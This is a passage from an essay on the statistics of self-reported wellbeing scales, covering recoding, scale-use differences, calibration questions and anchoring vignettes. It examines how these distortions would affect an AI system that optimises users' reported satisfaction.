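| 3 | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| 4 | 20% | 28% | +8 |

With equal steps, the new policy raises the average from 3.50 to 3.55. It makes already content users happier but leaves more users at the bottom of the scale, so a recoding can reverse the result. If the four steps, from lowest to highest, are worth 1.30, 1.19, 0.90 and 0.61 instead of 1 each, the policies tie. If the low steps are any larger relative to the high ones, the present policy has the higher average. The ranking would not have depended on the sizes of the steps if the new policy had also reduced the number of 1s and 2s.

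The same pattern underlies the dispute about whether economic growth has made Americans happier. Between 1973 and 2006, the share of "very happy" Americans fell as national income rose, but so did the share of "not too happy" ones. Kaiser and Vendrik find that growth was associated with slightly lower average happiness if the steps are equal, but with higher average happiness if the step up from "not too happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step up to "very happy". They consider a ratio of 2.11 intuitively possible. But the positive association is never statistically significant, even if the upper step shrinks to nothing, whereas Bond and Lang reported a significant one at high levels of skew.

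Kaiser and Vendrik disagree with Bond and Lang because the two pairs recode different things. Kaiser and Vendrik change only the numbers attached to the answers. Bond and Lang recode the underlying happiness, so they can also change happiness values within a category. The difference matters a great deal for Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave families in public housing vouchers to move to areas with little poverty. Among the families who moved, 26% were very happy and 17% were not too happy. Among comparable families who received no voucher, the figures were 24% and 29%. Because the movers did better on both measures, no recoding that keeps the three answers in order can give them a lower average.

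Bond and Lang reverse the result anyway. Their bell curves have means of 0.60 for the movers and 0.44 for those who stayed, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.79, and the order flips at c = 1.33. The reversal requires some of the "very happy" people who stayed to be far happier than any of the "very happy" people who moved. Bond and Lang suggest this could be true because a few families may have loved their old neighbourhood and found nothing like it in the new one. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals highly speculative, because the evidence for them would have to come from differences within a category, which the survey did not record.

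### How unequal the steps are

A test that allows every possible recoding will condemn many results that nobody has good reason to doubt. The more useful question is how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse a result, and whether real respondents use the scale so unevenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, have gone furthest in answering it. They measure the departure from linear scale use, where every step is the same size, by

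C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest standard deviation they could have).

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. A recoding with C = 0.1 is as uneven as a weighted average of 10% that extreme and 90% equal steps. The recoding that produced a tie in the satisfaction example has a C of 0.155, the lowest C that can produce one.

To find out what values are realistic, they surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Respondents first answered the life satisfaction question on the scale from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each number, and all the sliders except the two at the ends started in random positions. After reproducing a given uneven pattern to show that they understood the task, respondents arranged the sliders to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them when answering.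 Among those who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, after corrections for people who hadn't bothered to move the sliders far enough and for the roughly 36% who said they had been aiming for equal gaps. Very few had a C above 0.5.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear. That may understate it, because sliders left in their random positions would have had an average C of only about 0.3. People who space out numbers on a line also may not be reporting the spacing of their feelings. The other methods are reassuring because they don't all depend on this kind of introspection and mostly gave lower figures. In one, some respondents were told to treat the scale as evenly spaced, and comparing their answers with everyone else's gave a C of 0.119. In another, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height, which gave about 0.14. The same exercise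 with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.235 in another.

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied the plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20 to published research. They reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals, containing 28,522 estimates, and calculated the least uneven recoding that would change the sign of each estimate. Some recoding could reverse about 60% of the estimates, but a plausible one could reverse only about 25%. Most of these estimates were for background variables that the papers never discuss. Plausible recodings reversed virtually none of the estimates that the papers base their conclusions on and that had been statistically significant at the 5% level.

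This is a strong reply to Bond and Lang on the direction of effects. It is also evidence against treating wellbeing as a special case. In the top five economics journals, 41% of wellbeing estimates could be reversed by some recoding, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust. Economists measure risk attitudes and trust with similar scales and seldom worry about this problem.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found that estimates from natural experiments, randomised trials and policy reforms were harder to reverse than others, which is encouraging for a company that tests its policies on random samples of users. But statistical significance may not give the company the same protection it gives a typical survey, where an effect has to be fairly large to be significant and large effects are hard to reverse. With a million users under each policy, the 0.05-point gain in the satisfaction example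 would be highly significant, but a C of 0.155 would still be enough to reverse it. Among the published estimates with equally strong statistical evidence, those from larger samples were easier to reverse.

### Evidence from response times

Response times may supply some of the missing information. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) starts from psychologists' observation, dating from the 1930s, that people decide faster the further they are from the point of indecision. For example, people pick out the brighter of two lights sooner when the difference is large. Likewise, a very happy person should answer "happy" quickly, while someone who is only fairly content has to think about it. Response times would then help to distinguish between people who gave the same answer, and so to estimate the distribution that Bond and Lang regard as unknowable.

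Liu and Netzer tested this on about 8,000 people online. After each question about happiness, trust or preferences, they asked respondents to refine their answer, for instance from "rather happy" to either "very happy" or "moderately happy". In all 28 comparisons, those who then chose the more extreme option had answered the original question faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Liu and Netzer adjusted for how long each person took to state their marital status, since some people are quicker than others.

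When there are only two possible answers, the method compares the share of each group that has answered "happy" within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If group A has the larger share at every point, and group B has the larger share of "unhappy" answers at every point, then A is happier under any recoding. In the survey, the method always ranked group averages for satisfaction with work and with social life, but it ranked only some pairs of groups for happiness with life overall.

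The response-time method ranked no groups when the question had three answers. A slow answer in an outer category suggests that the person was close to the threshold. But the middle category has a threshold on either side, so moving away from one brings a person nearer to the other. Liu and Netzer take this as a reason to ask questions with only two answers and record how long people take to respond. An AI product that asks for a thumbs up or a thumbs down could do this easily. But the method requires everyone to have the same threshold between the two answers, and in its basic form it shows which group is happier, not by how much. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends it to questions about size, such as whether additional income brings less happiness to people who are already rich.

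### Ranking groups by their medians

Comparing medians instead of means is a much simpler way to avoid reversals. The median is the wellbeing of the person in the middle, and recoding doesn't change who that is. In the worked example, A's median is 1.0 and B's is 0.9. After the exponential recoding they become exp(c) and exp(0.9 × c), so A stays ahead however large c is. Like maximin, which depends only on the wellbeing of the worst off, the median depends on a single rank, so it needs only levels of wellbeing to be comparable.

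This immunity has a serious drawback when a system optimises the median. Suppose five users answer 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Raising the two lowest answers to 6 would add seven points of reported wellbeing but leave the median at 7. Raising the middle answer from 7 to 8 would add only one point but lift the median to 8. A system that maximises the median would therefore put all its effort into the third user, and its score would not fall if the first two sank to 0. Helping people far below the median would not improve its score unless it could lift them above the current median.

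The median can also miss widespread differences in answers when the scale is short. In the satisfaction example, it is 4 under both policies, although many users' answers differ between them. Statisticians can estimate a finer median from the share of answers in each category, but they have to assume where people are within the categories, and the median was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

### Why an optimiser needs the fragile part

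Knowing the direction of an effect is enough to decide between a harmless action and no action, but an optimiser mostly has to choose between benefits, or weigh a benefit to some users against a harm to others. Even when every available change would help, training pushes a system hardest towards whatever raises the predicted reward most. What the system learns to do therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gains, which are what recoding disturbs most.

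Kaiser and Lepinteur show this with unemployment and income. Across the nine studies in their collection that included both, unemployment lowered reported wellbeing and income raised it, and recoding mostly did not change those directions. They then divided the effect of unemployment by the effect of income to find how much income would make up for being unemployed. With income on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is a rise of about 10%, the average ratio could range from 2 to 5 under plausible recodings and from 1 to 10 under any recoding.

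A very large sample narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because more data doesn't reveal the sizes of the steps. In data on 1.2 million Americans, no recoding could make unemployment look beneficial. If the steps are equal, compensating someone on the median income of $54,000 for being unemployed would take about $226,000 a year. If C can be as high as 0.2, the amount could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

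A system that maximises average reported wellbeing might face such a choice when one option would raise the incomes of 30 users by about 10% each but cost another user their job. The gains add up to 3 on the logarithmic income scale. If unemployment is as bad as losing 2 on that scale, total wellbeing rises, and if it is as bad as losing 5, total wellbeing falls. Assuming equal steps on the wellbeing scale, the average effects in the nine studies put the loss at roughly 2.4, so the system would choose this option. But both a rise and a fall in total wellbeing are consistent with Kaiser and Lepinteur's findings about how people use the wellbeing scale, so by the standard of coherence used here, the average report does not settle the choice.

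A developer can use the same calculation to find out which choices the average settles. For any two policies, the developer can work out the least uneven recoding that would reverse their order. If no recoding reverses it, or only one with a C well above 0.2 does, the ranking is safe from this particular problem. In the satisfaction example, a C of 0.155 is enough to reverse the order, so the developer would have to treat the two policies as unranked or find out more about how much the lowest steps are worth to the people on them.

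## Differences between people in how they use the scale

A scale with perfectly equal steps can still mislead if people use it differently. One user may answer high whatever happens, and another may go from 4 to 8 after a change that would take most people from 5 to 7. The simplest model of these differences gives each person their own straight line:

r_i = a_i + b_i × w_i.

The shifter, a_i, moves all of person i's answers up or down. The stretcher, b_i, is always positive and sets how far their answer moves when their wellbeing changes. In the running example, Ana has a stretcher of 1. Ben, who tends to use strong language, has a stretcher of 2, so one of Ana's points is worth two of his.

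### Stretchers as hidden weights

When the same people live under both policies, the shifters cancel, as the separate origins did earlier. What remains is

average report under B − average report under A = (1/n) × [b_1 × g_1 + b_2 × g_2 + … + b_n × g_n],

where g_i is person i's gain in wellbeing from B, or their loss if it is negative. A developer who takes a plain average means to count everyone equally, but the stretchers act as weights on people's gains, and Ben's gains count double. Nobody chose these weights, and they appear nowhere in the system's code.

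The same quantity can be written in a way that shows when the weights do harm:

change in average report = (average stretcher × average gain) + covariance between stretchers and gains.

The covariance is positive if people with large stretchers gain more than others, and negative if they gain less. If the covariance is zero, the average report rises exactly when average wellbeing does, however much people's stretchers differ. But a system that decides who gains can change the covariance and raise its own score by increasing it.

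Suppose the system has 100 units of some resource to divide between Ana and Ben, such as hours of a human adviser's time. Each gains wellbeing equal to the square root of what they receive, so the first hours help most. The system maximises the sum of their reports, √x_Ana + 2√x_Ben. At the best split, moving a little more time to either person must raise the sum by the same amount:

1 / (2√x_Ana) = 2 / (2√x_Ben).

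This makes √x_Ben twice √x_Ana, so Ben receives four times as much as Ana.

| | Split that maximises reports | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for Ana and Ben | 20 and 80 | 50 and 50 |
| Gain in wellbeing for Ana and Ben | 4.5 and 8.9 | 7.1 and 7.1 |
| Total gain in wellbeing | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| Total gain in reports | 22.4 | 21.2 |

The two of them need help and benefit from it equally, so an equal split gives the highest total wellbeing. Moving from that split to the one the system chooses raises total reported gains by about 5% but lowers total actual gains by about 5%. Ana is hurt far more than the total shows, losing more than a third of her gain. With more users, the system gives each a share proportional to the square of their stretcher.

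### When shifters matter

Shifters no longer cancel out when a developer compares two groups of people, for instance to find out which country's users are doing worse. If people in one country think it rude to complain, their answers will be higher than those of people elsewhere with the same wellbeing.

Shifters also matter when a system directs help to the lowest scorers. Suppose it offers extra support to anyone who answers below 4. A user whose state most people would call 3.5, but who has a shifter of 1, answers 4.5 and gets nothing. Another, whose state most people would call 4.5, has a shifter of −1, answers 3.5 and gets the support. The system could remove the shifters by comparing each person's answer with their own past answers. But it would then select the people whose wellbeing had fallen most, and would miss someone who had been equally miserable for years.

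### Measuring how people use the scale

Bond and Lang's test of whether groups share a reporting function needs a question with at least four possible answers. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Two of the thresholds between answers are enough to fix that curve, so the remaining thresholds should fall in the same places for groups that use the scale in the same way. In every case Bond and Lang could check, those thresholds fell in different places, which could mean either that the groups use the scale differently or that happiness does not follow a bell curve. The test does not show how any particular person uses the scale.

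Calibration questions can show how people differ in their use of the scale, because the true answer is the same for everyone. If two people look at the same grey circle and one rates its darkness at 60 and the other at 75, the difference has to come from how they use the scale or from error. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 3,358 who passed strict quality checks. Respondents answered 33 questions about their wellbeing and 18 calibration questions, using sliders from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). Nine calibration questions were visual and asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region of an invented continent was. The other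 nine were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation to rate.

People who gave higher ratings to the circles, lines and regions also tended to give higher ratings to their own lives. The correlation between a person's average on the visual questions and their average on the wellbeing questions was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has no effect on how well someone's life is going, so some of the variation in reported wellbeing must come from habits in using the scale. The correlation was the same for the spread of people's answers. The correlations between vignette and wellbeing answers were much higher, at 0.39 for averages and 0.46 for spreads. Part of this correlation may arise because respondents filled in the missing details of a vignette from their own lives.

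To estimate a person's shifter and stretcher, Benjamin and colleagues compare their calibration answers with everyone else's. Suppose three circles get average ratings of 30, 50 and 70, and one respondent rates them 40, 50 and 60. Her ratings span 20 points while the averages span 40, so her stretcher is 0.5, and each of her ratings equals 25 plus half the average rating. Because a stretcher below 1 automatically raises the intercept (here, 25), the researchers measure the shifter near 60 instead of at zero. For a circle with an average rating of 60, her rating would be 55, so her shifter is −5.

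This method therefore treats a person's wellbeing as what the average respondent would report in their place. It puts everyone on a common scale but does not show that the steps are equal, so the problem of recoding remains.

### How large and how lasting the differences are

The differences are substantial. Shifters have a standard deviation of 7.9 points on the 100-point scale, and about 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6, where 1 is the average. If the average person would report an improvement as 10 points, someone at the bottom of that range would report it as 4 and someone at the top as 16.

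Characteristics such as age, income and religion do little to predict how someone uses the scale. They account for 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% of the variance in stretchers. After adjustment for other characteristics, people who attend religious services more than once a week have stretchers about 0.2 lower than people who never attend, while being unemployed is associated with a stretcher 0.13 higher. Even so, an average of these respondents' reports would give less weight to the gains of frequent attenders and more to those of the unemployed. Some developers might welcome the extra weight for the unemployed, but few would have intended either effect.

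How people use the scale depends partly on the topic. In a longer follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, and about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common across topics. The other two fifths was specific to particular topics, so a correction to life satisfaction ratings based on circles would miss it.

A second follow-up comparison, about seven weeks after the first survey, found that about 55% of the variance in shifters and nearly 90% of the variance in stretchers persisted. Repeated surveys are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Asking Ben every week for a year would average out his bad days but leave his stretcher at 2. But researchers could measure stretchers and correct for them, and a measurement would stay useful for a while.

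But measuring one person's stretcher accurately is hard. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error was 0.27, almost as large as the true standard deviation of stretchers, 0.29. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 130 of them. Dividing someone's answer by their estimated stretcher can also produce extreme values when the estimate is near zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations for a whole sample, and don't recommend correcting individual answers. Sample-level corrections are enough for most research, but not for a system that has to decide what to do for Ana.

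### What the correction changes

Correcting for scale use barely alters the usual findings about life satisfaction. Married respondents scored 9.7 points higher than otherwise similar unmarried ones before correction and 8.9 points higher after it. The estimate for income stayed at 5.1. The average rose only from 65.9 to 66.9. The uncorrected average was too low because people with larger stretchers tended to have slightly lower wellbeing.

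The correction matters more for anxiety. On a question where a high score means not feeling anxious, it reduced the advantage of married people from 4.7 to 3.1 points and halved the benefit associated with each step up in religious attendance, from 1.8 to 0.9. Its effect differs between the two questions because their average scores differ. Demographic groups rate calibration items similarly when the average rating is near 70, but their ratings differ more when it is near 55. Life satisfaction averages about 67 in this sample and freedom from anxiety about 54. An average may therefore be fairly safe to use for one wellbeing question but not for another, even with the same users.

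Measured inequality changes most. The variance of life satisfaction falls from 662 to 274, and the other three wellbeing questions that the researchers examined most closely also lose more than half of their variance. Only about a fifth of the reduction in life satisfaction's variance, or roughly an eighth of its original variance, comes from differences in scale use. The rest comes from removing response errors, such as careless slider movements, which required the researchers to assume that people make errors of the same size when rating their lives as when rating circles and vignettes.

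A check against known quantities suggests that the correction works in the right direction. Respondents rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and also gave their height in feet and inches. If scale use and response error were the only reasons the two answers differed, the standardised relationship between them would be 1 after correction. The correction raised it from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

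### Four assumptions behind the correction

In *Comments on*, a set of slides about the paper, Kaiser (2026) reduces the paper's assumptions to four. One person's scale use must be a straight-line transformation of another's. Everyone must perceive the calibration questions the same way. People must use the scale the same way for their own wellbeing as for the calibration questions. Their errors must be independent.

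The second and third assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Most people with a decent screen see the same grey circle, but they may not rate their lives the way they rate circles. Vignettes about life satisfaction are closer to the question of interest, but people may imagine very different lives from the same few sentences. The straight-line assumption has some support, because when the researchers plotted one demographic group's average calibration answers against another's, the points lay close to a line. It is harder to defend for life satisfaction, where people may disagree about which of two lives is better, not only about what number to give each.

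Kaiser, who also worked on the studies of unequal steps, considers the modest effect on regressions good news if it holds more widely. Because the evidence comes from online workers in one country, he would like to see the method tried in poorer countries, in established national surveys and on people's responses to interventions. The last of these is closest to what an AI developer would need.

Kaiser and the economist Alberto Prati each scored the paper 95 out of 100 in The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2025), a public evaluation that shares the paper's title. Prati called it "an extraordinary paper" but worried about the burden of extra survey questions. Large surveys have little room for them, and The Unjournal reports that he had doubts about how well the correction works with only two or three. He suspects that the burden on respondents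 is a major reason vignettes were not widely adopted in twenty years. Benjamin and colleagues replied that they would consider how few questions are enough as they finished a revision, which adds data from a large representative sample of Americans. The revision was not yet out when the evaluation appeared in November 2025.

### People who use only a few numbers

Some respondents don't fit the straight-line model because they use only 0, 5 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. *The econometrics of happiness* (Barrington-Leigh, 2024) estimates that 14% of adults in a Canadian survey of about 92,000 people simplified the life satisfaction scale in this way. Simplifying is more common among people with less schooling. Of those who had not finished high school, 9.1% answered 5 and 26% answered 10, compared with 3.7% and 20% of those with post-secondary education. In an international survey of 15-year-olds,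 weaker mathematics students were also more likely to give each of the three answers.

This rounding can put answers in the wrong order. A person who would answer 8 if they used the full scale may round up to 10, while a happier person who does use the full scale answers 9. If enough people round up, those who answer 9 may be happier on average than those who answer 10. Kaiser and Vendrik's test for recodings does not cover this case, because it assumes that a higher answer means higher wellbeing.

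Barrington-Leigh models the population as a mixture of people who use the whole scale and people who use only three points, and estimates what the second group would have answered on the full scale. In the Canadian data, this correction raises the estimated effect of income on life satisfaction by 17% and changes the estimated effect of finishing high school from slightly negative to slightly positive. In a much smaller survey, 39% of Indigenous respondents on the Canadian Prairies answered 10. Before correction, they seemed more satisfied than other Canadians with similar incomes and education, despite facing more discrimination and disadvantage. After correction, they seemed slightly less satisfied, though the difference was too small to be sure of. A developer who relied on the raw answers could have concluded that this group needed no extra help.

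The correction also moves more than a third of American states by ten or more places in a ranking of average life evaluations, although some of that movement is due to small samples. Rounding sometimes distorts results less. An estimated 31% of British workers simplified the scale when rating their pay, but correcting for this hardly changed the estimated effects of income and education, because about as many people rounded up as down. All these corrections require the model to separate education's effect on wellbeing from its effect on rounding, which it did in simulated data, where Barrington-Leigh knew the right answer.

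Some people use only 0, 5 and 10 on the scale. Suppose one of them rounds to the nearest of these numbers. Improving their wellbeing from 5.5 to 7 leaves their answer at 5, but improving it from 7.4 to 7.6 raises their answer to 10. A system that optimises reported wellbeing and can predict who is close to a threshold would get five points for the trivial benefit and none for the large one. The effects of rounding largely even out when averaged over many people with different levels of wellbeing, but a system that chooses whom to help can look for people just below a threshold.

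### The case for trusting the average

Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, argues that researchers can reasonably treat answers as comparable and evenly spaced until better evidence shows otherwise. He reasons that averaging removes random differences in how people use the scale, though not systematic differences between groups. If some people say 7 where others would say 6, and about as many say 5, the differences cancel out in a large sample. He compares this to a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, where individual guesses were often wrong but the average was very accurate.

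Plant also has a theory of why systematic differences should be small. People who answer a survey want to be understood, but they can't consult one another about what the numbers mean. So each tries to use the scale as others would, much as two strangers who had to meet in New York without arranging a place would both head for an obvious landmark. He thinks the obvious way to use a happiness scale is to treat the points as evenly spaced, with 0 and 10 as the realistic limits of how people feel, and that someone who used a different rule would be misunderstood.

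This makes answers comparable across cultures only if people everywhere have similar limits in mind. Plant concedes that a Dutchman and an Albanian may mean different heights by "very tall", because the men around them differ in height. But he expects the best and worst feelings to be much the same in every society, since people everywhere fall in love and lose those they love. This is plausible for happiness but less convincing for satisfaction with a chatbot, because one user may base their idea of a 10 on the newest model and another on a customer service menu.

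Plant's empirical evidence is suggestive. When a polling company asked people to place words such as "bad", "average" and "fantastic" on a scale from 0 to 10, their answers broadly overlapped. Average life satisfaction also puts countries in a believable order, with Finland near 8 and Afghanistan near 2. But individuals can still differ a good deal even when answers broadly overlap, and a scale that is good enough for comparing Finland with Afghanistan may not be good enough for measuring a difference of a tenth of a point between two versions of an assistant. Plant accepts that small differences between groups may exist, but concludes that they would overturn few, if any, of the standard findings.

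He adds that being unsure about how people use the scale is no reason to reject equal weights. If one group scores a point higher than another and we don't know whether that gap overstates or understates the real difference, our best estimate is still one point. We would need evidence of bias in a particular direction to prefer a different number.

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed people for decades in Germany, Britain and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital the following year. A single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social variables, including income, education and marital status, in 9 of 12 comparisons, though many of the margins were narrow. For moving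 house in Germany, the satisfaction rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the other variables 8.9%, where both models also controlled for age, survey year and stable differences between people. The relationship between satisfaction and leaving a home, partner or job was also close to a straight line.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the numbers are meaningless. It is weaker evidence on whether Ana's points equal Ben's, because the models compare each person with their own average. They show that people are more likely to leave a job after their own satisfaction falls. If Ben's satisfaction falls by four points and Ana's by two, and both are then equally likely to resign, both answers are informative, but Ben's stretcher is still twice Ana's.

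### Averaging when a system treats users individually

The estimates from Benjamin and colleagues partly support Plant's view. Most of the differences they found were between individuals rather than demographic groups. When a developer introduces one change for everyone, these differences largely cancel if people with large stretchers benefit as much as people with small ones. The average report then rises if the change helps people overall and falls if it harms them, and it becomes more reliable with more users.

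Randomly assigning users to two versions of a product helps balance stretchers between the two groups, but it does not guarantee this condition. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, people with large stretchers still get extra weight in the measured effect, which matters if they respond differently to the change. Random assignment also fails to balance scale use if one version changes how people answer.

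Personalisation does not by itself bring the problem back. If a system can choose the best style of reply for Ana without affecting Ben, how she uses the scale does not matter, because the style that makes her wellbeing highest also makes her report highest. The same holds for Ben. The problem returns when users compete for something, such as an adviser's time, a limited computing budget, or the default behaviour of a model that serves them all.

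The earlier allocation rule gives a sense of the cost. If stretchers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.29 and everyone benefits from resources in the same way, then

total gain under the system's split / total gain under an equal split = average stretcher / √(average squared stretcher) = 1 / √(1 + 0.29²) = 0.96.

The system loses about 4% of the possible gain, which many developers would accept. But someone with a stretcher of 1.6 receives 16 times as much as someone with a stretcher of 0.4, although the two need help equally. Adding users does not reduce this gap, because the system still gives each person a share proportional to the square of their stretcher. With more data, it also estimates the stretchers more accurately.

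Averaging also fails when the system picks a few people to help. Plant's noise cancels in the average over all users, but not among users whom the system selected partly because of it. Suppose the system can help only 1% of users, and each would gain the same amount of wellbeing. If it chose the users whose reports it expected to improve most, their average stretcher would be almost 1.8, so their reports would exaggerate the benefit by nearly 80%. If people's true gains instead varied as much as their stretchers, and independently of them, the chosen users would gain about 1.5 times as much as the typical user. A system that could measure wellbeing directly would choose users who gained about 1.8 times as much.

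Calibration questions could reduce these losses. By asking each user 18 of them, a developer could account for somewhat more than half of the variation in general stretchers, enough to bring the 4% loss below 2% if no other differences mattered. But differences in scale use specific to life satisfaction would remain, and few people would answer 18 questions about circles and vignettes before using an assistant.

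The evidence limits how much the worth of a point can differ between people, as the test of coherence requires. Between two individuals at opposite ends of the usual range of stretchers, a point may be worth four times as much for one as for the other, so a trade between them is safe only if the reported gain is more than four times the reported loss. The limits are much tighter for large demographic groups. If characteristics such as age and income explain 14% of the variance in stretchers, most such groups should have average stretchers between about 0.8 and 1.2, and a reported gain one and a half times the reported loss would usually be enough. That range comes from Americans answering online, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for users in other countries.

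## Using vignettes to put answers on a common scale

Rating grey circles shows how someone uses a slider, but not what sort of life they would call a 7. Anchoring vignettes come closer to showing that. Respondents read short descriptions of invented people and rate them on the same scale they use for themselves. If a Dane rates the same description higher than an Italian does, the method attributes the difference to how they use the scale.

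King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, and the World Health Organization was soon using it in about 80 countries. The paper uses an example from Sen to show why the method was needed. People in Kerala live longer than those in any other Indian state but report the most illness. People in Bihar, where life expectancy is low and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Ranking the three places by these answers would make Bihar look the healthiest.

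### From two sets of ratings to one scale

Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their lives at 6 out of 10, as they did under policy A in the first example. Each then rates the lives of two invented people. Omar has lost his job and lives alone, while Lena has steady work and several close friends.

| | Rating of Omar | Rating of Lena | Rating of own life | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
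| Ben | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The simplest correction uses only how people place themselves relative to the invented people. A person's rank is 1 if they place themselves below Omar, 2 if level with him, 3 if between him and Lena, 4 if level with Lena and 5 if above her. J vignettes give 2J + 1 ranks. Ana thinks she is doing better than Lena and Ben thinks he is doing worse than Lena, so Ana ranks higher even though she and Ben gave the same answer.

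This correction is easy to apply but coarse. If Ben had given Omar, Lena and himself the same rating, his wellbeing could be anywhere from Omar's level to Lena's. The ranks also have no common unit. They are enough for a rule based on the position of the worst off, but adding up wellbeing requires knowing how much each person gains.

A second version provides a unit by assuming that everyone's reporting function is a straight line, with a personal shifter and stretcher. Ratings of two invented people are enough to work out both numbers. Setting Omar's wellbeing at 0 and Lena's at 1 gives

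wellbeing = (own answer − rating of Omar) / (rating of Lena − rating of Omar).

Ana's wellbeing is then 1.5 and Ben's is 0.75. Under policy B, where Ana answered 4 and Ben answered 9, Ana's falls to 0.5 and Ben's rises to 1.5. The average report rises from 6 to 6.5, but corrected total wellbeing falls from 2.25 to 2. If Ana and Ben see the same distance between Omar and Lena, two extra ratings from each of them are enough to settle the choice that the original four answers left open.

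### Thresholds that differ between people

Real answers contain errors, and many surveys offer only a few categories, so researchers usually use a statistical model instead of this formula. In the model, people answer by comparing their state with a set of personal thresholds. In an example from King and colleagues, a 45-year-old in a country where few people live long might call themselves elderly, while a 45-year-old in a richer country might choose "middle-aged" because their threshold for "elderly" is higher.

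For life satisfaction, the model works as follows. Respondent i perceives their own wellbeing as w_i plus a random error, and picks category k if the result lies between their thresholds τ_i,k−1 and τ_i,k. They perceive the wellbeing of invented person j as θ_j plus a random error, and compare it with the same thresholds. The thresholds depend on the respondent's characteristics, V_i, such as country, age and education:

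τ_i,1 = γ_1 × V_i

τ_i,k = τ_i,k−1 + exp(γ_k × V_i).

Researchers estimate the γs from the data, and the exponential keeps the thresholds in order. A similar equation relates w_i to the respondent's characteristics.

Without vignettes, high wellbeing or low thresholds could explain high Danish answers equally well. But θ_j has no subscript for the respondent, so in the model Carry and John, two invented people in the Danish study below, are equally well off whoever reads about them. If Danes also rate these invented people unusually high, the only explanation within the model is that Danes have lower thresholds.

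A survey can ask only a random subset of respondents to rate the vignettes, then apply the estimated thresholds to everyone else. But this works only because the model assigns the same thresholds to people who match on country, age and the other measured characteristics. Benjamin and colleagues found that such characteristics explain little of the variation in how individuals use scales, so the model is better suited to comparing groups than individuals.

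Both versions of the method make two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the invented person's state the same way, apart from random error. The second, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the invented people.

Vignette equivalence can fail unexpectedly. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. In interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and judged them less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

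### Political influence and eyesight

King and colleagues tried the method on a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. They surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002, soon after Mexicans voted the long-ruling party out of power. The Chinese respondents nevertheless reported having more say than the Mexicans did.

The vignettes described five people who lacked clean drinking water. Moses, who had the least political influence of the five, could not vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. In the statistical model, the Chinese led by 0.67 standard deviations before correction and trailed by 0.36 afterwards. The corrected order is much easier to believe, although nobody had a direct measurement of political influence to check it against.

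They did have one for eyesight. In surveys in China and Slovakia, respondents said how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and half of them took an eye-chart test. The test showed that the Chinese had considerably worse vision. The average Chinese respondent could see from 6 metres what a person with normal sight could see from 10.8 metres. For the average Slovak, the equivalent distance was 8.0 metres. The respondents' own answers showed almost no difference between the countries until they were corrected with the vignettes, after which the Chinese had worse eyesight by 0.46 standard deviations. This is better evidence than the political example because the chart doesn't depend on anyone's idea of "mild" or "severe" difficulty.

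### Danes, Italians and a widow who plays bridge

Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011) applied the method to life satisfaction in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* They used answers collected in 2006 and 2007 from 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with slightly over 60% of the Italians.

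Respondents also rated how satisfied two invented people were. John is 63, lost his wife two years ago and has stopped working because of heart problems. His grandchildren visit regularly, but he can't afford expensive presents for them. Carry is a 72-year-old widow who owns her house, plays bridge twice a week and goes on holiday with friends, but has painful arthritis. Nearly 80% of Danes rated Carry as satisfied or very satisfied, while under 40% of the French did. For John, the figure was over 20% in Denmark and under 10% in France and Italy.

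Angelini and colleagues then compared people with similar incomes, health and family circumstances across countries. The numbers here are in standard deviations of the model's random error, with Germany set at zero.

| Country | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Sweden | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| France | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Czech Republic | −0.25 | −0.45 |
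| Italy | −0.46 | −0.08 |

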